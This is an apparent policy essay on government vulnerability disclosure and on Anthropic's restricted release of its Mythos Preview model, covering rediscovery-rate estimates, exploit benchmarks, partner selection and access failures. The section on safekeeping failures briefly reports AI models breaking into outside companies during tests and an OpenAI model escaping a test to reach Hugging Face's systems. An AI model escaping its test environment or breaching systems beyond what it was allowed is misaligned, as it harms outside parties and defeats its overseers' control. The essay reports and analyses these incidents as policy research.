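Congress had also asked how many of the disclosed flaws the makers then patched. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) answered that the intelligence agencies don't collect this information. But under the charter, an agency that reports a flaw should follow up with the maker so that the board can judge whether the maker's response was adequate. So the agencies either don't follow up or do so without counting the patches.

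### A policy without a law

The duty to report these figures to Congress is the only part of the process set by statute. A president can rewrite the rest, though the administration must tell the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day that the default could easily be reversed, so that the government keeps a flaw unless there is a reason to disclose it. The PATCH Act, a bill introduced in 2017, would have established the board by law, but Congress did not pass it.

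Nobody outside the government takes part in the decisions or can appeal against them. The usual reply is that other departments argue for the public, and some evidence supports this. A former official quoted by Lincoln Daily News described Homeland Security as often the most vigorous "dove", pressing for disclosure before somebody else found the flaw. But a serving official said in the same article that the share of serious flaws disclosed had not jumped since the National Security Council took over. That could mean that the NSA had been deciding well on its own, or that the departments favoring disclosure seldom won. Vote counts would help settle this, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. Wyden's office considers even the secret reports to Congress inadequate for oversight.

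Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can assess the risk of keeping a flaw. She says even Microsoft often can't tell how many other companies have built a piece of its code into medical devices or banking machines. Responders to the Log4j flaw also had trouble finding out where the affected code was used. A board that doesn't know about most users of the flawed code will probably underestimate the danger to them, which is a reason to favour disclosure more than its own estimates suggest.

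Rob Joyce, who ran the process when the charter appeared and had previously led the NSA's hacking unit, argued that keeping some flaws is necessary against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", in a statement quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). This is a fair argument for having exceptions, but it is not a reason to keep the number of exceptions secret, since publishing it would barely help attackers.

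Other critics think the process discloses too much. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that Dave Aitel and Matt Tait consider it ill-equipped for such technical and operational questions. The article adds that if others rarely find the same flaws, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one. The decision therefore depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, the share of secretly held flaws that someone else finds within a given time.

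### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL for two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found it within days of each other. In 2017 two groups of researchers tried to measure how common such coincidences are.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart had rare access to data from a working stockpile. It covered 207 exploits that a private group, which they call BUSBY, had developed between 2002 and 2016. They checked whether each flaw had since become public through a patch, mailing list, blog or book. They then modelled an organisation that, once a year, discarded exploits for flaws that had become public. In the median year, other people had found and disclosed 5.76% of its stock. Over the full 14 years, the share was about 40%.

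The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, which can reconcile some of the estimates of the American stockpile. An agency that kept five flaws a year would eventually hold about 35, which fits Healey's "dozens". If it kept two dozen a year, as Healey thought the NSA might have done before 2014, it would hold about 165. Healey and the former operator who spoke of "hundreds" could therefore both be roughly right if they were describing different years.

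Bought exploits lasted a much shorter time, 1.4 years on average. If government purchases are similar, the flaws that the charter exempts from review because of secrecy agreements are also the ones other people find soonest.

Ablon and Bogart could detect a second discovery only when somebody made the flaw public, so a flaw that Russian intelligence also found and kept secret would not count as a second discovery. They say they measured the overlap between private and public finders, not between rival stockpiles, which is the overlap a government most wants to know about. Their data also came from one group, and outsiders can't check it.

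Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' public records of reported flaws to estimate how often different people find the same one. The first version, published in July 2017, put the yearly rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%, according to a Naked Security report at the time. Critics soon found errors. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted that many of the duplicates for Google's Chrome browser came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

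They rechecked the Chrome records by hand and published the revised paper in October. It covers 2,679 serious flaws, of which 340, or 12.7%, had at least two separate finders. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for Google's Android phone software. The 3.5% rate for OpenSSL is nearly worthless, because the records list a single finder even for Heartbleed.

Herr and colleagues had also suggested in July that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew this claim because nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA's flaws resemble the ones in a browser's bug database.

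These records probably miss many second discoveries. Once a patch is out, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw, and criminals and spies never have a reason to. Other features of the data raise the rediscovery rate. Rewards draw many people to the same products. When a well-known researcher publishes a flaw in one component, others start looking there, so their discoveries are not fully independent. Flaws that are easier to find are also rediscovered more often. At Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, people rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those in the next severity class.

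RAND's own data also contain a higher rate, which nearly removes the apparent twofold disagreement between the two studies. Ablon and Bogart also tracked the 127 exploits that had good enough dates, starting from the day BUSBY found each one. Half became public within 5.07 years. This is what a constant rate of about 13% a year would produce, and that rate is almost exactly the revised figure from the bug databases. The 5.76% is a median across years, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it, and it covers a mixed stock that includes exploits which had already survived for a long time. An agency deciding whether to keep a newly found flaw should use the higher figure.

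### A hundred flaws kept for three years

Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws, and each year other people find a fraction *r* of those that are still secret. After one year the share still secret is 1 − *r*, and after *t* years it is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *t* times. The share that somebody else has found is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

At 5.7% a year, other people know of roughly 16 of the 100 flaws after three years, since 0.943³ is about 0.84.

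| Yearly rate | Where the rate comes from | Flaws known to others after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 16 |
| 10.8% | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 29 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all products | 33 |
| 13% | Ablon and Bogart, median lifetime | 34 |
| 15% to 20% | Herr and colleagues, before the revision | 39 to 49 |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 52 |

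The best single estimate is that others also find about a third of the flaws an agency keeps. Some of those finders would report the flaws to the maker, so the share that attackers use may be smaller. Even then, the agency loses its exploit when the maker learns of the flaw, and users have gone without a patch in the meantime.

The formula assumes the same rate every year, which is doubtful. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second discoveries came within a month of the first. If this is typical, a flaw that no one else finds in the first few months is fairly unlikely to be found again, and the three-year figures are too high. The charter's first yearly review would then come after most of the danger has passed, and a review after one month would be more useful. But the clustering may partly reflect patching, because most of these flaws were patched within weeks and people then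 stopped reporting them. BUSBY's flaws had no such cutoff, yet a quarter of them became public within a year and a half, which also suggests a higher risk early on.

The number of people searching also matters. If 5.7% is one rival's yearly rate, and five equally good rivals search independently for three years, a flaw has to go unfound by each rival in each year, or 15 times. The chance of that is 0.943 to the fifteenth power, about 41%, so the rivals would find about 59 of the 100 flaws. Treating 5.7% as one rival's rate tends to overstate this total, because Ablon and Bogart measured discoveries by everyone who published, but their figure also leaves out discoveries by people who didn't publish.

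### When the finders use similar models

The calculation with five rivals treats each search as independent. This was roughly reasonable when the searchers were people with different training and habits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public finders discovered so few of the same flaws partly because they used different methods, and that different finders could often discover the same flaws, even deeply buried ones, if everyone searched in the same way. If an agency and its rivals all run similar AI models, they search in much the same way.

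A hypothetical program has 1,000 flaws. For a certain model, 100 of them are easy, and it has a 90% chance of finding each one in any one run. The other 900 are hard, and it has a 1% chance of finding each. An agency that runs the model once finds 99 flaws on average, 90 easy and nine hard.

A rival who found 99 flaws at random would have about 10% of the flaws on the agency's list. A rival who found the same number by running the same model as the agency would have 82% of them, including 81 of the 90 easy ones but almost none of the hard ones.

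Adding more rivals with the same model exposes few extra flaws. Five of them would together find nearly all of the easy flaws and perhaps one of the hard ones, or 91% of the list, missing only the few that the agency's model found by luck. If each rival instead had an independent 82% chance of finding any given flaw, the five would miss almost nothing. Similar models therefore make a single rival far more dangerous to the agency's secrets, but the second, third and fourth rivals matter less than the formula implies.

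This lets the board test whether others are likely to find a flaw, which it used to guess. Before voting to keep a flaw, the board could have someone who doesn't know about it run widely available models on the same software several times. If the models find it, the agency should assume that others will too. A flaw that no model finds in 50 runs is much more likely to deserve the label "nobody but us". But the test can't account for a foreign laboratory's unreleased model, or for a rival who spends a hundred times as much on the search, so not finding the flaw would be weaker evidence than finding it.

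The number of flaws would also overwhelm the process. The government disclosed 39 in 2023, while Mythos Preview found thousands within weeks, too many for a board that meets monthly to debate one at a time. In 2026, Healey and Daniel themselves proposed replacing the process. If disclosure were automatic whenever a common model could find the flaw, the board would only have to debate the hard cases.

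### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain published its own procedure in November 2018. Under it, GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, discloses a flaw by default. When somebody proposes to keep one secret, a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers the proposal first. If they don't agree, the case goes to an Equity Board, usually chaired by an official from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The centre's chief executive oversees the decisions and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and then to the Foreign Secretary. At least once a year, GCHQ reviews each flaw it has kept.

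The criteria are similar to the American ones: whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much the agencies need it, and how much danger it poses to Britain and its allies. The exceptions are similar too. Flaws that a partner government has already reviewed aren't reviewed again, and GCHQ may leave out flaws in products whose makers no longer issue patches.

Fewer departments take part in Britain than in the United States, and the defenders who chair the board work for the agency that does the spying. But Britain has a safeguard that the United States lacks. Since 2022 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises surveillance, has had a legal duty to oversee the process. The commissioner can examine individual cases and publishes an annual report. This oversight provides much more accountability than a yearly count of disclosures, although the people exposed to a flaw still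 can't take part in the process.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, apply to companies and researchers, not spies. A maker of software or network equipment that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days, usually long before a patch exists. Researchers need the ministry's agreement to publish a flaw before the patch is released, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

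There is decent evidence that the intelligence services can see these reports. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced them from the ministry to a national response centre, which shares them with partners including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In 2022 Microsoft reported that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, which it thought was likely due in part to the new rules. But it didn't identify an attack that used a flaw reported under the rules, and Chinese agencies could also have become better at finding flaws themselves.

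The rules also don't always work as written. Alibaba told the ministry about the Log4j flaw 19 days after telling Apache, although the two-day deadline applies to a product's maker and Alibaba didn't make Log4j. China doesn't appear to have become more secretive when powerful models arrived. Mosk finds that Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after April 2026, and that the share published by independent bodies didn't change. These figures show that the flaws eventually became public, but not who saw them first.

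The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Since 11 September 2026, they have had 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

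The European duty is narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting. A spy who read the reports would therefore learn only about flaws that at least one other party had, and the 72-hour notice needs to describe the flaw and the exploit only in general terms. Even so, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter in 2023 that dozens of government bodies would soon have a running list of unpatched flaws, which would tempt both spies and thieves. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a report when wider circulation would be dangerous. Fewer people then see it, but the first team still has a copy, and the CIA's Vault 7 leak showed how badly a government office can guard such things.

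None of these duties applies to European intelligence agencies. If an agency finds a flaw in a router, the act doesn't require it to tell anyone, including the manufacturer.

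## Private developers as holders from April 2026

In early 2026 none of these rules governed what an American AI company did with flaws it found in other people's software. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process binds government agencies, and the European duty, which had not yet started, falls on a product's maker. When Anthropic found thousands of serious flaws in products it hadn't made, it decided for itself whom to tell and who else could use the model that found them.

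### How the capability arose

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at finding software flaws to its general ability to write and reason about code. Other developers competing to sell programming assistants will therefore probably reach the same capability, whether or not anyone has decided that they should have it.

Aisle, a security startup, began running its own AI system on open-source software in mid-2025. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that outsiders had confirmed more than 180 of the flaws it found by April 2026, including all 12 that the encryption library OpenSSL fixed in a single security release. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had long received AI-written reports that were mostly nonsense. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux, said that good ones suddenly began to arrive in early 2026. The lead maintainer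 of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was spending hours a day on them. Willison (2026) collected their remarks in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

AI models became able to find flaws before they could reliably write exploits for them. Anthropic had its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to turn flaws it had already found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

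### What outside testers measured

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on the model. In the first, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025.

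The second test was an attack on a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

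The network was also easier to attack than a real one because the model started inside it, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. A later version of the same model completed this network six times out of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed a second simulated network, on which the first version had got stuck.

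*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far AI models get in exploiting a flaw they already know about. It gave each model the patches for 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It divided the work of building an exploit into 16 stages, the last of which is running any code the attacker likes. Software checked each stage, so a model could not pass by claiming success. Mythos Preview reached the last stage for 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight public models reached it under the same conditions, although GPT-5.5 did once when it used OpenAI's own programming tool. On the public scoreboard, where models could also receive occasional hints, Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 stages and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.5, according to The Decoder.

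A second academic test, *ExploitGym*, found a much smaller gap. It covered 898 flaws in browsers, Linux and other programs. Mythos Preview produced exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company network (later version of Mythos) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Browser engine, normal defences on | 18 of 41 flaws | 0 of 41 flaws |
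| Mixed software, standard defences off | 157 of 898 flaws | 120 of 898 flaws |

The software's normal defences may explain much of the difference. ExploitBench left them on, while ExploitGym switched them off for its main results, so Mythos Preview's lead seems to be largest on hard targets. But ExploitGym also stopped every model after two hours, which penalises slow models, whereas ExploitBench limited the number of steps.

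Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen such tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also explains why Schneier and Mosk could read the evidence so differently. Some early comparisons used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the older tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

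All of these testers needed Anthropic's permission. Lee and Brumley published full records of the public models' attempts but tested Mythos Preview under an agreement with the company. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain said it was hard to judge the model's importance while independent researchers couldn't test it. AISI's testing partly addresses this concern, because a government body has less reason to flatter the company, but Anthropic still decides who may test the model.

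### Small models and false alarms

Aisle challenged the idea that only a restricted model could do this work. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight detected a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder to detect. One small model explained it fully, while another classed the code as sound.

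Fort acknowledges that finding the right piece of code is a large part of the job. When he showed six of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, they also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials.

In a large program, even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false reports than real ones. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a model finds all ten but also flags 5% of the sound functions. It produces about 510 reports, and a maintainer has to read 51 of them, on average, to find one real flaw. If the model then tries to build an exploit for each report and this removes 99% of the false alarms, about 15 reports remain, ten of them real. Skill at writing exploits therefore helps defenders too. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity,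 since earlier models were already good at spotting flaws.

Curl's experience supports this. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code when Mythos Preview searched it and found one minor flaw. AISLE later used a simple program to scan entire codebases without telling it where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using a very small model. AISLE sells a competing service, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it published its tool and the records of its earlier tests for others to check.

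Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview probably limited who could write exploits against well-protected software much more than it limited who could find flaws. This supports the restriction, because attackers need exploits more than most defenders do. It also weakens any claim that defenders without Mythos Preview were helpless. Fort worried that organisations would believe they were helpless and put off using tools they could already get.

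### How Anthropic chose its partners

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, all based in the United States. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic picked them and the more than 40 other participants. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and test their own systems by trying to break in.

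Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Once the credits ran out, other participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

Everyone else had to wait or ask for access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Willison, an independent programmer without access, thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams a head start.

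On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU agency ENISA reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA soon lost access under a US export order, while Cisco and some other early users kept theirs.

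Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is sensible when places are scarce, but it favours widely used software over software that a smaller group can't do without, such as a drug pump program in a few hundred hospitals. Outsiders also can't assess some of the choices, because Anthropic has not named all its partners. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* could report only that a small number of Indian organisations had joined.

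The programme had about 200 participants. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme was serving at most one in a thousand of them.

### From invitation to application

In August Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to more defenders through security companies and offered open-source developers $35 million in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it replaced its partner list with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

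| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Checking flaws, studying malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Applicants prove who they are and describe their work. A company that wants Red Team access also needs evidence of competence, such as professional certificates, and must check its employees' backgrounds. No tier allows mass destruction of data, extortion or interference in elections. Work for customers needs separate approval. These rules are much easier to assess than the choice of partners in April, because anyone can read them and compare them with who gets access.

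The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier. Operators of foreign power grids and payment networks may therefore need American officials' cooperation to test their own systems with the most permissive version of the model.

Anthropic normally keeps records of what participants do to detect misuse, and those records may include the flaws they find. Careful monitoring could therefore leave one company holding the findings of hundreds of organisations, which would be a very attractive target for thieves. Some customers are exempt from record-keeping, and Anthropic is developing a system that would let other customers store the records themselves. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the system as combining automated monitoring with no data retention by Anthropic. If the system works, it would remove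 much of the conflict between oversight and secrecy.

OpenAI, by contrast, sold GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards against misuse, and offered vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards for finding flaws and studying malicious software. According to Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA, the company reasons that criminals will use whatever tools they can get, so the best protection is to equip trusted defenders faster. OpenAI calls this "controlled acceleration". Anthropic has since moved towards the same arrangement, selling a filtered model to the public from June while vetting people who want looser filters. Employees at both companies still decide who counts as a defender.

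### Reasons to leave it with developers

A developer can act before anyone else knows a decision is needed. Anthropic had been searching for and reporting flaws for weeks when it announced Mythos Preview. Before it could act, a government would have had to learn of the model, find a legal power to control it and decide whom to trust. The American board that reviews secret software flaws meets only once a month.

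The developer also knows the model best. AISI's results rose from three completed attacks to six under the same model name because Anthropic had supplied a newer version. An outside regulator could easily approve one version and then find customers using another. As Dahl argued about nuclear weapons, no one can determine whose safety should come first from this kind of knowledge alone, but whoever decides will need it.

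The best reason for a private developer to hold the model may be direct control, because the company can tighten its filters or end a customer's access without asking anyone. Giving the weights to an agency would create a second copy that thieves could steal, unless the company deleted its own.

A private holder can also refuse a government. Early in 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal attacks or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by barring it from defence contracts. When an agency wants to use a company's model, a harmful use needs the consent of both. But this protection lasts only as long as the company's leaders keep refusing, and another company may agree to what the first refused. Rostoum notes that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview by then.

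### Power without a mandate

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* approves of Anthropic's decision to restrict the model but objects that the choice was left to the company. No American regulator could have ordered the restriction or stopped Anthropic from releasing the model to everyone. A less cautious company might even publish the weights. California's and New York's laws on advanced models require companies to disclose risks but don't let officials halt a release. The European Union requires companies to reduce serious risks but doesn't specify by how much.

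This is a lack of authorisation, and good conduct doesn't make up for it. Under Simmons's distinction, Anthropic was justified in reporting a flaw in OpenBSD, but reporting it gave Anthropic no right to decide which countries' hospitals would search their software first. Anthropic's shareholders and directors authorised it to run a business, and its customers accepted its terms, but the people who depend on the software neither authorised it nor accepted any terms.

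Just Security proposes that a regulator should test powerful models and be able to block their release. That would restrain a reckless company, but it would hardly have affected Anthropic in April, because the regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, and Anthropic had already decided not to. Anthropic would still have held the model, used it and chosen its partners without anyone's approval. A law meant to limit the holder's power would also have to cover use inside the company and access for selected customers.

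In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says he thinks a democratic state can have a legitimacy that a company can't, because the state exists to serve its people and answers to them, while a company exists to sell products and earn returns. The argument works well for Americans when the holder is an American agency, but the owner of a router in Kenya has no more say over the NSA than over Anthropic.

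Commercial interest makes the problem worse. Schneier on Security suggests that Anthropic made "a virtue out of necessity", since Mythos Preview was very expensive to run and the company seemed to lack the computers for a general release. Hinting at dangerous abilities without letting people check them could also raise the company's value. Independent tests have since shown that the abilities were real, but they can't show whether Anthropic would have held the model back if selling it widely had been cheap.

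The partners have interests of their own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, took part in Glasswing from the start, and sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Axios points out that access to the best models now gives such companies an advantage over competitors. A partner might want to protect the public and still prefer that its rivals wait. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose partners to reward investors, and any reasonable list would include companies whose software runs on billions of machines. An independent committee could have chosen many of the same companies without the conflict of interest.

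Although Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, it told the US government in June about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newer models, according to Masnick and Gellis (2026). The disclosure was a real check on Anthropic, but Amazon has private reasons for what it reports and when.

Zittrain argues that software companies don't bear all the losses when their software fails, and that AI has mostly developed as the internet did, with private companies in charge and the government as one more customer. That makes it hard to see who, if anyone, considers the public interest. Glasswing's free credits helped with the first problem by paying for searches for flaws that software makers had neglected, but Anthropic could end the credits at any time.

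The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that this dependence could grow. The leading AI companies are only a few months apart, but if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of that length could become too large for anyone else to match. Governments would then need the leading company's model to defend themselves against it. Keeping several companies level would spread the power, but it would also push them to race and neglect safety. The blog therefore calls for outside verification of what the leading company does. In 2026 the gap had not grown that large, since GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview on some tests, but the risk is a reason to set up checks before a company becomes indispensable.

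### Failures of safekeeping

A small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get it. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model regularly, though not for cyber attacks, and still had access when Fortune (2026) wrote about it on 23 April.

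Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no sign that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group had access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could shut the group out, whereas the NSA could not cut off anyone who had copied EternalBlue. But the restriction had failed on its first day, and the harmless result depended on the group's intentions.

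In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies during security tests earlier in the year and that nobody had noticed at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). The company blamed a configuration error that had connected the tests to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that one of its models had escaped from a test and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither developer had intended an attack, and both disclosed what had happened, whereas the NSA did not disclose EternalBlue before it was stolen. But the two companies are asking people to trust them with a capability they had already used against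 outsiders by accident.

In October, AI agents run by Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, got into some of Anthropic's business systems within 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. The agents got in through commercial software that many companies use for sales and administration. They reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

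Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some business contacts and basic account records. It said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and had not reached the weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed the route the same day and told federal officials. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had looked at as little data as possible.

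Cathedral sells security tools to governments and companies, so it gains from an alarming story. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's findings for the Post. He judged that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic responded far faster than the CIA did to the Vault 7 theft, and its defences around the weights held. But staff may discuss unpatched flaws in messages and meetings, and any ordinary business system that contains those details needs the same protection as the model.

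Anthropic's record on integrity is mixed. It limited access and reported flaws as it had announced, and it published a first account of Glasswing's results within the promised 90 days. It was less good at keeping the capability where it said it was, and two of the three failures involved suppliers.

### Who can check or challenge a developer

Anthropic gave outsiders one way to check on it. For many unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check it against the hash. They can then confirm that the company knew about the flaw in April and measure how long it took to tell the public. An intelligence agency could also publish hashes without helping attackers. The method can't show whether a holder is keeping back other flaws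 that it never hashed.

Accountability requires penalties as well as information, but few people can penalise Anthropic for breaking a standard of conduct that is mostly its own. European officials were due to gain powers in August 2026 to enforce their rules on AI models, but the vague standard makes a breach hard to prove. Customers can leave, though a defender that depends on the best model would mainly hurt itself by leaving. Rostoum writes that Anthropic was in effect "behaving like a regulator", since it set the terms of access and disclosure. A public regulator normally has to give reasons for its decisions and answer to a court, but Anthropic's published rules let it narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

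An organisation that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. People who only depend on the software have even less chance to object. A hospital can apply to search its own systems, but it can't ask Anthropic to examine the drug pump software it buys from someone else, or complain that Anthropic searched a video player first. Anthropic could improve this by letting health regulators and consumer groups nominate software for it to search, and by publishing its reasons when it declines. Neither change would give anyone new access to the model.

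## Measured effects of restricted access in 2026

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first so they could repair their software before attackers had an equally good model. Thomas Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, published the most detailed test of this plan in November 2026. Mosk collected records of 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026, along with evidence of who found each one and whether attackers used it.

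### Separating the model's effect from everything else

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in the partners' disclosures after April 2026 with the change in a group that never got the model, which indicates how much the partners' disclosures would have changed anyway. A before-and-after count of the partners' disclosures alone would be misleading, because public AI tools were improving and disclosures were rising in many places over the same period.

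Mosk's first group has 13 members: the eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. They disclosed an average of 29.2 flaws each per month before they had access and 115.5 afterwards. Total monthly disclosures by Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from all its models, rose 23%, from 157 to 193. If disclosures by the average member of Mosk's group had grown at that rate, it would have disclosed about 36 flaws a month. It disclosed 3.2 times as many, and the difference is the model's estimated effect under this method.

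Microsoft and Google dominate this simple comparison because they disclose so many flaws. Mosk's main estimate gives every company's proportional change the same weight, and on this measure access raised disclosures by about 120%. With only 13 partners, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 40% to 240%. The partners' disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so trivial flaws do not account for the increase.

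### Whether the two groups are comparable

Anthropic chose large American companies whose software many others depend on, so its partners differ from the Chinese companies in more than access to one model. Most of the 267 Chinese companies are far smaller, and all of them disclose flaws under China's state rules. Five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws.

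Mosk looked for signs that these differences had produced the result. The two groups showed no clear divergence in the months before the partners got the model. When Mosk moved the launch date back a year as a test, the method found no effect, as it should. The estimate stayed between 100% and 140% when any single partner was left out. Independent researchers received credit for more flaws in Chinese products after the launch than before it, 142 a month compared with 113. This makes it less likely that China started hiding flaws in April, which would have made the partners look better by comparison. Mosk also added Russian companies to the comparison, but they had disclosed only ten flaws in the period, so this check adds almost nothing.

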